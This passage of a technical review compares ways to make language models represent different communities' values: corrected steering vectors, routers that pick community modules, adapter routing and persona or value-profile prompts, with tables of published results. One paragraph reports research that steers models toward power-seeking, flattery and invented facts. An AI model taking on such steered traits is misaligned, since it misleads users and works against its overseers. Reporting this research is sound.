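The hidden state now moves by 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1 along *d*₁ and by 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0 along *d*₂. The same formula works for any number of vectors without further training, as long as none is an exact combination of the others.

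The correction lengthens the steering vector, in this example from 1 to about 1.4, so the vector disturbs the hidden state more to achieve the same movement along *d*₁. With an inner product of 0.87, the coefficients grow to about 4.1 and −3.6 and the length to 2.0.

The calculation also does not guarantee any particular effect on the text, because it controls the hidden state at one layer and the model then processes that state through every later layer. Experiments would have to test whether readers notice less of the second value.

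### Four values and 200 climate questions

In Llama-3.2-3B, the inner products between Pan and colleagues' four vectors ranged from 0.54 to 0.87, with social justice and duties to future generations the closest pair. About three quarters of the variation among the vectors lay along a single direction that all four shared almost equally, which the researchers interpret as a general tendency to be opinionated. Some of this overlap may come from the method, because every vector is a persona average minus the same neutral average. Vectors for political parties or countries would also share that subtraction if researchers built them this way.

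To measure spillover in text, they generated a steered and an unsteered answer to each question and asked a language model, DeepSeek-Chat, which one emphasized a given value more. The target effect is the steered answer's win rate on the requested value, with ties counted as half a win. Spillover is its average win rate on the other three values. For both, 50 percent means no change. The net steering effect is the target effect minus spillover, so it is zero when steering raises all four values equally.

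| Method, Llama-3.2-3B | Target effect | Spillover | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Mean difference, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |
| Classifier weights, uncorrected | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8% |
| A separate layer for each value | 50.6% | 49.1% | 1.5% |

The correction more than doubled the net effect, a statistically significant difference. But the target effect rose by only 1.6 points, so the steered answers focused barely more on the requested value. Most of the gain came from spillover, which fell well below 50 percent, meaning that the corrected answers emphasized the other three values less than the unsteered model did. Based on the geometry, the correction should have left those values unchanged. An answer of limited length may have less room for them, or the later layers may respond to the subtraction more strongly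 than assumed in the calculation. Either way, a community that cares most about social justice but also cares about accuracy would get answers that put less emphasis on accuracy.

The averages also combine very different results for individual values. The corrected net effect was 23.2 percent for social justice but 2.7 percent for duties to future generations. Steering worked much better on questions that already involved the requested value (21.5 percent) than on others (8.2 percent). It seems to be better at amplifying considerations that a question already raises than at introducing new ones.

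Part of the correction's advantage may come from stronger steering. The published inner products imply that the corrected vector for social justice is about 2.2 times as long as the uncorrected one. Pan and colleagues discuss the larger coefficients as a possible threat to text quality, which suggests that they did not scale them back. In a test on 20 questions, uncorrected steering at strength 45 had a net effect of 11.7 percent, about the same as corrected steering at the usual strength of 26 (10.4 percent). At equal strength settings the corrected version always did better, and at 45 it reached 32.7 percent. With only 20 questions, these results could easily be off by 10 points, so the test can't settle how much of the advantage would remain if the added vectors were equally long.

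Results on other models were weaker. On Llama-3.1-8B, with newly extracted vectors of the same kind, the correction raised the net effect from 1.0 to 3.4 percent on 100 questions. The appendix gives 1.2 and 4.0 percent for what appears to be the same comparison. On Qwen2.5-7B, the net effect rose from 2.5 to 7.2 percent on 50 questions. Pan and colleagues suggest that effects are smaller on the 8B model because its vectors overlap less. That could explain why the correction helped less, but not why steering had so little effect without it, and Qwen's vectors overlapped even less although its effects were larger. The method was tested on only three models, of 3 to 8 billion weights, so these results give no basis for predicting how it would perform on a much larger one.

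The researchers also steered with more values at once, dividing the same subject more finely.

| Number of values | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.9% | 14.0% |
| 8 | −3.5% | 9.0% |
| 10 | −3.4% | 6.7% |
| 12 | 6.0% | 17.8% |

At eight and ten values, uncorrected steering raised the other values more than the requested one. Pan and colleagues attribute this to growing overlap among the vectors. But the overlap was greatest at twelve values, where uncorrected steering did about as well as it had with four. The tests with more than four values used 50 questions each, and the choice of values may matter as much as their number. The more reliable finding is that the correction helped at every list size, by 8 to 13 points. It helped by a similar amount (2.5 to 14.2 percent) in a separate test on medical ethics, mostly because of one value, respect for evidence.

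### A plain instruction does about as well

The simplest alternative to a steering vector is an instruction to emphasise the requested value. On the same 200 questions, the instruction had a net effect of 16.9 percent, compared with 14.0 percent for corrected steering. The difference is not statistically significant.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Pan and colleagues tested three versions on 50 of the questions. The short instruction scored 12.6 percent, a longer one that described the value scored 21.5 percent, and a persona prompt scored 29.2 percent. Corrected steering scored 15.3 percent on those questions, about half the persona prompt's score, even though the vector is built from personas and is meant to capture what a persona prompt does to the hidden state.

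Steering and prompting can also work together. Adding the short instruction to corrected steering at half strength gave 27.7 percent on 100 questions, and the text was about as fluent as with corrected steering alone. At full strength the combination reached 37.3 percent, but the text became less natural, as measured by how predictable it was to the model. The researchers combined the vector only with the weakest of the three prompts, so it is unclear whether steering would add much to the strongest.

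A vector offers finer control than an instruction in one respect, because a developer can set its strength to any number and reuse that exact setting, while the effect of an instruction depends on its phrasing. Pan and colleagues do not claim that readers could notice the effect of small changes in strength.

### How far to trust the judges

Individual judgments about emphasis were unreliable. DeepSeek-Chat rated almost half of the comparisons in the main experiment as ties. GPT-4o judged 7,200 of the same comparisons and gave the same verdict on 59 percent of them. Adjusted for chance, their agreement was 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two judges' averages were much closer. Corrected steering scored 15.3 percent with one judge and 15.4 percent with the other.

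Pan and colleagues also had people judge 240 of the comparisons without knowing which answer was steered. Agreement between the majority human verdict and DeepSeek-Chat's was 0.51 on the same scale, and agreement among the three people who judged every item was 0.41. The researchers excluded one of the five annotators, whose verdicts matched neither the other people's nor the model's. Excluding someone partly for disagreeing with the model somewhat inflates the 0.51.

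| How often people chose the steered answer | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the requested value | 15% | 33% |
| Judging another value | 12% | 14% |

These figures support the claim that the correction makes steering more specific. However, people noticed more of the requested value, while DeepSeek-Chat's judgments mostly showed less of the others. The human percentages are not directly comparable with the model's because a tie counts as not choosing the steered answer. The study also does not report how often people preferred the unsteered answer, so it cannot confirm that the other values lost emphasis.

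### New tasks and several vectors at once

Pan and colleagues drew their 200 test questions from the 1,255 they had used to make the vectors. A community module has to work on questions and tasks its developer never saw, and there is evidence that steering vectors often fail on these.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 features of writing style on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They made the vectors from short general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, and chose the best layer and strength for each. Even on similar questions, results varied widely by feature. Bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the easiest to produce in both models, while rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences were among the hardest. Vectors seem to work best for features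 that run through a whole text and are already common in the models' writing.

Many vectors then lost much of their effect when the researchers used them to write summaries and emails, especially summaries. Part of the drop may come from using a different judge and scale for the new tasks. Style is also easier to recognise than a community's outlook. Still, a vector made from short survey-like questions could plausibly fail in the same way if a system such as Modular Pluralism used it to write a comment on a news story.

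Combining vectors weakened them further. When Subbiah and colleagues applied two at once, using five different methods, the average score for expressing each feature fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100 compared with using one vector alone. Methods that kept the text coherent generally expressed the features less. On Qwen, one averaging method scored 97 for coherence and 36.5 for expression, while giving each vector its own layer scored 40.5 for coherence and 49.9 for expression. With four vectors, most methods produced little or none of the requested style. One method subtracted from the second vector whatever it shared with the first, at least when both worked best at the same layer. It did no better overall, so removing overlap may not be enough to make several vectors work together.

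Wicaksana and colleagues' method, SYNC, keeps the vectors separate by choosing a layer for each one as the model generates text. Before each token, it measures how closely the hidden state at each layer points in the direction of each vector, then compares that figure with its usual level and with the figures for the other vectors. SYNC adds each vector at the layer where it stands out most, and this layer can change from one token to the next. While the model processes the prompt, SYNC also adds the average of all the vectors at every layer, with a strength that fades toward the end.

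The researchers tested SYNC on seven undesirable traits that matter for AI safety, including seeking power, flattering the user and inventing facts. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B toward three or four traits at once and measured how quickly each trait grew as the steering strength increased. SYNC had the steepest growth in 21 of 28 cases and beat both rival methods significantly in 15. For power-seeking in Llama, with mean-difference vectors, the slope was 0.365 for SYNC, 0.216 for vectors in fixed separate layers and 0.026 for a single averaged vector. A low slope is unsurprising for the averaged vector, because if four vectors are at right angles, their average moves the hidden state only a quarter as far along each one.

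However, most of SYNC's improvement came from steering the prompt. When Wicaksana and colleagues tested SYNC's parts separately, choosing layers while the model wrote significantly affected steerability in only one of four combinations of model and vector type.

SYNC also pursues a different goal from the Gram matrix correction. Wicaksana and colleagues count it as a success when a prompt designed to bring out one trait also brings out the others, which Pan and colleagues would count as spillover. A system that generates six separate comments from six modules needs the kind of control that Pan and colleagues measure, and it has no reason to apply the vectors together. Applying several groups' vectors to one answer risks the averaging that separate models were meant to prevent. For example, if two communities' vectors are equal and opposite, they cancel out and the model answers as if it had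 not been steered.

Steering toward a value can also make a model get facts wrong. Niranjan, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *On the Limitations of Steering in Language Model Alignment*, steered GPT-2 XL, a small, old model, toward equality and impartiality. In a story about a hiring decision, the steered model chose a candidate on merit instead of religion, but in another story it wrote that a man on trial was not a party to the case. A few examples from such an old model only illustrate the risk.

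### From values to groups

Pan and colleagues represent a group of stakeholders by how much it cares about each value, which the lists in V-RoLoRA don't record. A group might give a weight of 0.7 to economics, 0.3 to accuracy and 0 to the other two values, and the correction turns these weights into coefficients. The weights could come from a survey of the group's members, which would add information that persona prompts lack.

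Few communities care about only one value, so requests that mix several are a more relevant test. The evidence for steering on these requests is weak. Across five mixtures with equal weights, the net effect was 1.9 percent with the correction and −2.6 percent without it, but the difference is not statistically significant. A plain instruction that named the values reached 6.2 percent. The correction did particularly badly when the requested values were similar. For social justice and duties to future generations, a pair that an environmental movement might well hold, corrected steering scored 3.5 percent and uncorrected steering 15.5 percent. The formula needs large coefficients that partly cancel to move two nearly parallel vectors by exact amounts while holding the others still.

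A deeper problem with treating a group as a set of values is that people can emphasize the same value and still disagree on a question. Someone who cares mainly about economics may support nuclear power because it provides steady electricity, or oppose it because plants are expensive to build. Both answers would get the same score for emphasis on economics, but a survey would record them as opposite views. Steering can therefore fully succeed in making a model emphasize a group's values and still leave it with the opposite position from the group's.

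A vector for a group would have to capture positions as well as emphasis. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) tests country vectors as a comparison for its own method, DISCA. For each country, the researchers prompted Phi-4 to answer as someone from that country who holds a value on which the country scores high in the World Values Survey, and also as someone with the opposite values. They used the mean difference as the country's vector and added it at layer 32 with a strength of 1.5.

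The survey determines only which value is used to build such a vector. Phi-4 still supplies the picture of a person from that country who holds the value. The second prompt in the example also leaves out the country, so the vector mixes the effect of the nationality with the effect of the value. If two countries score high on the same value, their vectors would differ only because of what Phi-4 associates with each country's name.

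The researchers say the country vectors' result is consistent with a mismatch between one fixed direction and a target made up of six attributes. Unlike a fixed vector, DISCA can adjust to each scenario. They add that a more thorough search for directions, using several layers and better prompts, might do better. The experiment is therefore modest evidence against one simple way of making country vectors, but it doesn't show how well vectors trained on people's own answers or writing would represent a country.

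Pan, Wicaksana, Subbiah and their colleagues relied mainly on language models to judge whether the steered text showed a value, trait or style. None compared that text with what members of a group say. VISPA, Zheng and colleagues' system of value vectors, comes closer, because its tests include distances between distributions of answers. But it also selects the values for each question, so a good score depends on that choice as well as on the vectors. To find out what a group vector can do by itself, researchers would need to test vectors for several groups against survey answers, as Williams and colleagues did with the Reddit adapters.

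## Routers that choose one community module for each query

A system with too many modules to run them all has to choose among them. Zheng and colleagues' system, for instance, picks six of its 31 value vectors for each question. A router goes further and picks one whole module before the system writes the answer, so the other modules add no computation. The module can be a full model, an adapter or a steering vector. A router chooses once for the whole response, whereas the gate in CuMA selects experts again for every token and layer. Because a router never blends modules, it can keep the communities' views fully distinct, but only if it sends each request to the right module.

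### What the router has to go on

Routers differ mainly in the information they receive. The simplest routers receive only the query, perhaps with a short description of each module. Others also receive the user's stated group, such as "Catholic" or "living in Kenya". If every group has its own module, a lookup table can then choose the module. A system can also predict the group from the user's wording or earlier messages, then route as if the user had stated it.

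Another option is to have every module write a comment and let the main model choose among them, as in the steerable mode of *Modular Pluralism*. The main model can then base its choice on what each module wrote, but the choice depends on how the main model represents the group. If that representation is a stereotype, the main model may pick the most stereotyped comment.

Choosing among finished comments also saves no computation, because every module has to run. In their appendix, Feng and colleagues estimate that steerable mode adds only 1.7 percent to the computation of a main model with 405 billion weights, reasoning that only the best-fitting community model has to run. But in the method they describe, the main model reads all six comments before choosing, which would add about 10 percent. The 1.7 percent estimate applies only if a router chooses the community model before any comments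 are generated.

### How a router learns, and what counts as right

A developer can prompt a language model to do the routing or train a small classifier for it. Training requires example queries, each labelled with the best module. For tasks with correct answers, the developer can produce the labels automatically by running every module on a query *q*, comparing the outputs with the correct answer and taking the module *i*\* with the highest score. The classifier gives each module a probability *p*(*i* | *q*), and training minimises the average of

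−log *p*(*i*\* | *q*)

over the examples.

This procedure fails when no answer is correct for everyone, because the best module then depends on the group as well as the query. Suppose that 70 percent of the people who ask a question belong to group A and 30 percent to group B. A classifier that receives only the question minimizes its loss by giving A's module a probability of 0.7 and B's module 0.3. A router that always takes the more probable module then sends everyone to A's, which is the wrong module for the 30 percent who belong to group B.

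The developer also has to define the "best" module. It could be the one trained on the user's own community, but that assumes the module represents the community well. It could instead be the module whose answers are closest to the community's survey answers. This tests the assumption, but it may send Kenyan users to a module trained on Indian text because that module happens to score better. It could also be the module whose answers users rate highest, though users may prefer answers that flatter them. Each definition produces different labels and therefore a different router, so a routing accuracy figure means little unless the definition is stated.

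### The query shows the topic but not the perspective

A supporter and an opponent of stricter gun laws can both type "Should it be harder to buy a handgun?" A router that receives only those words can identify the topic but not which community's answer the person wants, so it must choose the same module for both people. The separation between the two groups on that question is therefore zero, however different their modules are. A larger or better-trained router cannot fix this, because the information is not in its input.

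Averaging also removes the separation, but it distributes the error differently. In the earlier example of two equal groups with 80 and 20 percent answering yes, an averaging model is wrong by 30 points about each. A router that sends both groups to the first group's module is right about the first and wrong by 60 points about the second, so the average error is still 30 points but falls entirely on the second group.

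The argument does not apply to every query. A query's wording can suggest the user's perspective, as when one person writes "unborn child" and another writes "fetus". Communities also ask different questions. Someone who asks how to manage diabetes while fasting for Ramadan probably wants an answer informed by Muslim practice, and the query is enough to find the right module. Where groups agree, any of their modules will do. A query-only router can therefore work when communities ask different questions, but it fails when they answer the same question differently. Such disagreement is the main reason to build community modules.

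For the distributional aim, a router could avoid the problem by choosing modules at random, in proportion to each group's share of the population. Over many queries, the answers would follow the same kind of weighted average that Modular Pluralism computes, with only one module running per query. The answers would match the population overall, but each person would get the view of a randomly chosen group.

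Choosing one module makes the least sense for the Overton aim, because one community's comment includes other communities' views only if it happens to describe them.

### The single-module baseline in Modular Pluralism

Feng and colleagues tested a router as one of their baselines. They call it a mixture of experts, although it picks one whole community model instead of blending several. The main model chooses the community model, takes its comment as input and then answers. The table gives accuracy for aligned main models.

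| Test and main model | Main model alone | One routed module | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope, ChatGPT | 60.0% | 45.5% | 73.0% |
| Value Kaleidoscope, Llama2-13B | 21.0% | 35.0% | 52.2% |
| OpinionQA, ChatGPT | 53.1% | 46.0% | 56.4% |
| OpinionQA, Llama2-13B | 44.8% | 40.3% | 50.8% |

The router made three of the four results worse than using no community model. The exception was Llama2-13B on the three-way Value Kaleidoscope test. When each of the three answers counts equally, Llama2-13B scored 33.0 percent alone, no better than random guessing, and 40.5 percent with the routed module. Llama3-8B fell from 58.9 percent alone to 44.6 percent. All five main models with published results on this test scored between 35.0 and 45.5 percent with a routed module, compared with 21.0 to 60.0 percent without one. The main models seem to have relied heavily on the one comment they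 received, whether or not it helped.

According to the appendix, the main model acted as the router. It received the instruction and a description of each community model, and was asked to pick the one that best fit the task. For OpinionQA, the researchers list a sentence naming the person's group only for the prompting baseline and the full system, so the router apparently chose without being told the person's group. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, which reran the baseline with the official code, also describes a choice based on the input scenario.

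On these two tests, the full system and the router both answer with only one comment in view, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of using one module instead of six. Unlike the router, the full system chooses after all six comments are available, and it chooses for a stated value or group. On Value Kaleidoscope, its prompt also includes a request to comment on the situation with respect to the value, and the researchers do not list this request for the router. ChatGPT's 27.5-point gap on that test could come from any of these differences.

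The OpinionQA result does not clearly confirm the argument about perspectives either. ChatGPT alone beat the router by 7.1 points, although, like the router, it apparently wasn't given the group's name and so would have given every group the same answer. A single answer can score well because many groups share the same most common answer. The router probably scored lower because its comments led ChatGPT away from popular answers. With the comments, accuracy by political party stayed at 45.7 percent, but accuracy by sex fell from 53.1 to 44.0 percent and by religion from 54.6 to 45.0 percent. Comments from a partisan module may do the most harm when the groups are not partisan.

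Receiving only a single comment from the router also made ChatGPT slightly more certain, lowering the entropy of its answers on OpinionQA from 0.40 to 0.35, whereas the full system had raised it. In Shetty and colleagues' health tests, the router lowered entropy for seven of the eight aligned main models. Sending each query to one module thus tends to reduce both the spread of the answers and the separation between groups.

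### Covering several views with one module

The original Overton results mostly fit the expectation that one module covers too few values. When a second entailment model judged coverage, aligned ChatGPT covered 24.7 percent of the listed values with no module, 27.3 percent with one routed module and 54.9 percent with all six. Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B also covered far more with six modules than with one. Llama2-7B was the exception. It covered 14.7 percent with one module and 15.0 percent with six, both less than it covered with none.

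The health tests gave the opposite ranking. Shetty and colleagues found that, for all eight aligned main models, the response based on one module covered more values than the summary of six, by 0.1 to 5.8 points. Longer responses tend to score higher on this measure, and the single-module responses were longer for six of the eight models. But with Llama2-7B, both kinds of response averaged the same length, and the single-module responses still scored 19.6 percent, compared with 15.4 percent for the summaries. With Llama2-70B, the single-module responses were shorter and still scored slightly higher.

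This is hardly a success for routing. A plain instruction to reflect diverse views beat the router with all eight models, and six of them covered more values with no help than with the router. More likely, the main models summarised six comments so poorly that receiving only one did no harm.

Zheng and colleagues use a query-only selector to find several relevant values, a task that suits it better than finding one person's view. An entailment model scores how strongly the query relates to each of 31 values, and the system steers toward each of the top six separately. The researchers compared this with using six random values and a fixed list of ten basic values. The table averages their results on health questions over six main models.

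| Values used | Values covered (Overton) | Steerable accuracy | Distance from survey and moral targets (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six at random | 34.7% | 48.3% | 0.272 |
| Ten fixed | 36.3% | 50.4% | 0.251 |
| Six selected | 36.7% | 51.1% | 0.226 |

Selection helped with the distributional aim, where it beat random choice for every main model. For the Overton aim it added only two points of coverage, and with Qwen2.5-7B randomly chosen values did slightly better. An example in the paper suggests one reason. For the scenario of destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from cancer, the reference values include property rights and environmental protection. The selector chose benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement, with scores between 0.85 and 0.94. It could not have chosen property rights or environmental protection, because a router can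 only choose perspectives that already have a module, and neither is in the pool as such.

### When errors fall unevenly

Even a router that receives information about the group will make mistakes, and they need not affect all groups equally. The following numbers are invented. Suppose 80 percent of a majority and 20 percent of a minority answer yes to a question, and each group's module reproduces its figure exactly. The router sends 90 percent of the majority's requests and 60 percent of the minority's to the right module, and the rest to the other group's. The answers people receive are then

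majority: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

minority: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 44%

The gap between the groups halves from 60 points to 30, even though both modules are perfect. In general, if the router is right with probability *a* for one group and *b* for the other, the gap is multiplied by *a* + *b* − 1. It disappears when *a* + *b* = 1, for example when both probabilities are 0.5 or when the router is always right for one group and never for the other.

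The majority's figure is off by 6 points and the minority's by 24. Overall scores could easily hide this difference. If the minority makes up a tenth of users, the router is right 87 percent of the time, and the share of yes answers across all users is 71 percent, close to the true 74. The minority would also look more divided than it is, because 44 percent is much closer to an even split than the true 20 percent. An evaluator who looked only at the spread of answers within the group might mistake routing errors for diversity of opinion that the system had preserved.

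A system that averages 44 percent because of routing errors also treats people differently from one that blends the modules. The minority's own module answers six in ten of its requests, but the other four get answers written entirely from the majority's perspective, and users have no obvious way to tell which kind they received.

### Recent routers for adapters

Most current work on choosing adapters concerns tasks such as translation and question answering. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) describes LoRAuter, a router that needs no training of its own. It starts from a list of tasks, each with up to 200 example questions and answers. For each task, it tests the available adapters on the examples, repeatedly drops the weakest and tests the rest further, then records the best one. An embedding model turns some of the task's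 example questions into vectors, and their average represents the task.

For each query, the system computes a vector and finds the tasks whose vectors are closest to it in direction. It then blends the outputs of those tasks' adapters, giving more weight to closer matches. If the number of matches is set to one, the system becomes a router in the strict sense, using only one adapter per query.

Dhasade and colleagues tested LoRAuter on 48 tasks with Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion weights, scoring each output against a reference answer. They compared it with an "oracle" that always uses the adapter trained on the given task. With all 48 adapters available, LoRAuter on the smaller model reached 101.2 percent of the oracle's performance. When they removed the matching task and its adapter, it reached 88.4 percent with a blend of three adapters and 81.8 percent with the single best one.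 With 1,567 public adapters in place of the original 48, the blend reached 85.7 percent on unfamiliar tasks.

With LoRAuter, a developer could add community modules without retraining the router, and could use a small set of examples to check which module works best instead of trusting its label. But the method relies on queries from different tasks looking different, as a translation request and a logic puzzle do. Two communities may ask about gun laws in the same words. If the database listed communities instead of tasks, their vectors on that topic would be nearly identical, and LoRAuter would give their adapters nearly equal weights. It would then blend opposed views, which routing was supposed to prevent. Choosing only the closest match would make the result depend on small, incidental differences in wording.

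A more promising adaptation would list each topic separately for each group and use that group's survey answers as the examples. The system could then find the module that best matches, say, older Kenyans on health questions. It would still need information with each query about which group's view the user wanted.

Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, ask when it is worth consulting another adapter. Other methods often add adapters when a prediction is uncertain. Their method, VI-MoLE, instead estimates how much the next adapter would reduce the remaining error. A small network learns this from training examples on which all the adapters have run. After *k* adapters, the remaining error is

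*R*ₖ = KL(*p*_all ‖ *p*ₖ) + β × (extra loss compared with using all adapters)

where *p*ₖ is the prediction so far, *p*_all is the prediction with every adapter included, and the extra loss counts as zero if using all the adapters would be no better. The system spends its computing budget where the expected reduction is largest and declines to answer if too much error remains.

The paper reports an average accuracy of 78.1 percent on common-sense questions, compared with 76.0 percent for a method that always uses the same number of adapters. These results deserve caution because the abstract doesn't mention any, much of the experimental section reads as a plan, and the caption of the only figure says it is not experimental evidence. The idea is still useful, but the target would have to change for communities. Its first term measures distance from the combined prediction of all the adapters,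 so a community that disagrees with the rest would count as a source of error.

A formula that Saliencro and colleagues use for disagreement among adapters fits communities better. Let *p*ᵢ be the answers of group *i*'s module, *w*ᵢ its weight, *p̄* the weighted average and *H* entropy. Then

*H*(*p̄*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*H*(*p*ᵢ) + Σ *w*ᵢ KL(*p*ᵢ ‖ *p̄*)

The first sum is the disagreement within groups and the second is the disagreement between them. If two equally sized groups answer yes 80 and 20 percent of the time, the average is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.72 comes from within the groups and 0.28 from the difference between them. If both groups are evenly split, the total is also 1 bit, but all of it comes from within the groups. A router that used only total uncertainty would treat the two questions alike, even though either module would do for the second question and the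 first requires identifying which group the user has in mind.

### Guessing a user's group or asking for it

A system could try to guess a user's group from what they write. None of the experiments above tests this, so we have to rely on arguments for and against it.

Guessing a user's community avoids having to ask, and it may work when the user has already mentioned their country or faith. It works less well from indirect clues, particularly for small groups. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a minority makes up 10 percent of users, and that 30 percent of its members use a certain phrase, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Among people who use the phrase, the minority's share is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.09), or 25 percent. Although the phrase is three times as common in the minority, someone who uses it still probably belongs to the majority. A router built to minimize total errors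 will therefore tend to misroute minorities more often, producing the uneven errors in the earlier illustration.

A correct guess can also cause harm. To route by religion or politics, the system has to infer something the user may have chosen not to reveal, and it may store the result. Users who never asked for a group's perspective would have little reason to suspect they were getting one, and they cannot correct an inference they do not know about. They may also disagree with their group. If the module always gives the group's most common answer, the system stereotypes users twice, first by assigning them to a group because of how they write and then by assuming they hold its usual opinion. Feng and colleagues warn that a badly designed set of community models could itself reinforce stereotypes.

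Asking the user avoids the hidden inference. Answering "Whose perspective would you like?" reveals less personal information than answering "Which group do you belong to?" The first question also doesn't assume that people want to hear from their own side, so it serves someone who wants to understand an opponent. It fits the steerable aim too, in which the attribute is part of the request. Users could still choose only among the modules the developer had built, and they would soon tire of frequent questions.

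A system could interrupt users less often by asking them to choose only when the modules disagree substantially, as measured by the second sum in the formula above. Measuring this requires running every module, which routing is meant to avoid, but a small model could learn to predict the disagreement from the topic. If the user declines to choose, the safer default on a contested question is to present several communities' answers, which also requires running more than one module.

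## One model told which group to speak for

When users say whose perspective they want, a system may not need a router or any modules. It can name or describe the group in a single model's prompt, which adds no weights and lets a developer change the wording immediately. All the designs in the previous sections take more resources, so they are worth building only if they represent groups better than a prompt does, and they have not done so consistently. Persona prompts did worse than Reddit adapters on single questions but reproduced the links between questions better. A plain instruction did about as well as corrected steering vectors, and much of CuMA's fidelity came from the profile in its prompt.

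A prompt can give only a group's label, such as "a Hispanic woman", or describe the group's values in detail. A developer can also train one model to answer from whichever perspective the prompt names. This training changes the model's weights, but all the groups still share the same weights.

### What a bare label does

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whether a label moves a model's answers closer to those of the group it names. They used 43,402 human ratings of how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite work emails were, all on five-point scales. For each text and group, they scored the match between the model's distribution *p* and the group's distribution *q* as

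*s*(*p*, *q*) = 1 − EMD(*p*, *q*) / 4,

where EMD is the earth mover's distance and 4 is its maximum on this scale. The effect of a label is the score with the label minus the score without it.

One Reddit comment in the data criticises men who make laws about women's bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the midpoint and one found it very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, Llama 3.1 70B put 84 percent of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the two most offensive ratings. The label still raised the published score from about 0.64 to 0.67. Four raters are too few to show what women think in general, but the example shows that a label can improve the overall match while removing a minority view within the group.

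Occhipinti and colleagues ran 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over all groups, labels had little effect on the instruction-tuned models, because they moved predictions toward the ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. The harm was greatest for offensiveness ratings, where naming two attributes at once made it worse. It also occurred in larger models.

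Without any label, the models already matched White and college-educated raters best. The gap in scores between White and Black raters averaged 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. However, the uneven effect of labels appeared only in the instruction-tuned models, and the researchers suggest that the tuning may have caused it. Each text had only about six ratings in total, so the group distributions are rough. The researchers therefore checked their group comparisons using each group's most common rating, which depends less on the shape of the distribution.

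Group labels can also cause problems in free text. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five models write self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity. The self-descriptions for nonbinary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were less varied and used more words that set them apart from the default groups. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5 percent of the texts for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8 percent for any other ethnic group.

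### Describing a group's values

A value profile can add information about a group that its name does not supply. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, built profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5 percent of the OpinionQA data and kept the rest for other uses. For each answer option *i*, they estimated how strongly it supports or opposes a value *v*, on a scale from −10 to 10. A language model produces these estimates by ranking a text against others whose scores are already known, which proved more stable than asking it for a number. The group's score for the value is then

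*S*ᵥ = average over questions of ω Σ *p*ᵢ*I*ᵥ(*i*)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the group that chose option *i*, *I*ᵥ(*i*) is the option's score, and ω measures how closely the question's options relate to the value in meaning. Suppose 70 percent of a group chose an option that scores +6 for security and 30 percent chose one that scores −4. Before the relevance weighting, the question contributes 4.2 − 1.2 = 3. A group whose members all chose an option scoring +3 would get the same result, so the profile discards disagreement within the group at this step.

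The researchers then rescaled the scores and put the resulting profile in the prompt. One of their scaling methods bases half of each score on the group's rank among the other groups. If they used it for the prompts, it would have moved the groups' scores further apart even on values where the groups barely differed.

They compared the profile with Modular Pluralism and with a prompt that gave only the group's label. The figures are the percentage of questions on which each method predicted the group's most common answer, in the order label / profile / Modular Pluralism.

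| Groups by | Qwen3-32B | Phi-4 (14B) | GLM-4-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 56.7 / 59.7 / 38.8 | 60.3 / 57.2 / 44.9 | 62.5 / 58.7 / 49.1 |
| Education | 58.3 / 60.8 / 41.6 | 57.5 / 56.2 / 41.9 | 58.8 / 56.2 / 47.6 |
| Income | 56.6 / 60.9 / 40.2 | 55.3 / 52.5 / 41.4 | 60.5 / 61.1 / 46.9 |
| Ideology | 54.9 / 55.1 / 36.6 | 58.3 / 59.1 / 43.4 | 59.9 / 58.8 / 48.0 |
| Party | 51.9 / 53.2 / 36.4 | 52.6 / 55.4 / 42.1 | 59.8 / 58.9 / 47.7 |
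| Race | 58.1 / 61.6 / 39.9 | 42.8 / 52.5 / 44.3 | 48.9 / 60.4 / 48.2 |
| Religion | 57.1 / 59.3 / 41.1 | 44.5 / 57.4 / 44.1 | 57.7 / 58.8 / 47.8 |
| Sex | 58.1 / 61.2 / 38.0 | 52.6 / 54.3 / 40.9 | 51.7 / 58.9 / 45.8 |
| All examples | 56.6 / 59.1 / 39.3 | 51.2 / 55.7 / 43.2 | 56.8 / 59.1 / 47.7 |

The profile had the best average with all three models. It beat the label in every category on Qwen3, but in only five of eight on Phi-4 and four of eight on GLM-4. On party and ideology, the categories that political community models were built for, it gained at most 2.8 points and sometimes did worse than the label. A party's name probably conveys most of what a list of its values would. The largest gains were on race and religion, mostly where the bare label had done unusually badly. Some of the benefit may come from offsetting a harmful label, which would fit what Occhipinti and colleagues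 found, but Kim and colleagues did not report accuracy without a label.

Even a prompt with only the group's label beat Modular Pluralism in 23 of the 24 comparisons. In the original experiments with ChatGPT, the community models beat prompting by 7.5 points on this kind of test. Modular Pluralism also scored lower with Qwen3-32B (39.3 percent) than Feng and colleagues reported with the much older Llama2-13B (50.8 percent). Comments from small community models may make a stronger main model's answers worse, or the two evaluations may differ in some other way. I take this as strong evidence against attaching 7B community models from 2024 to a newer main model, but weak evidence about community models built to the same standard as that main model.

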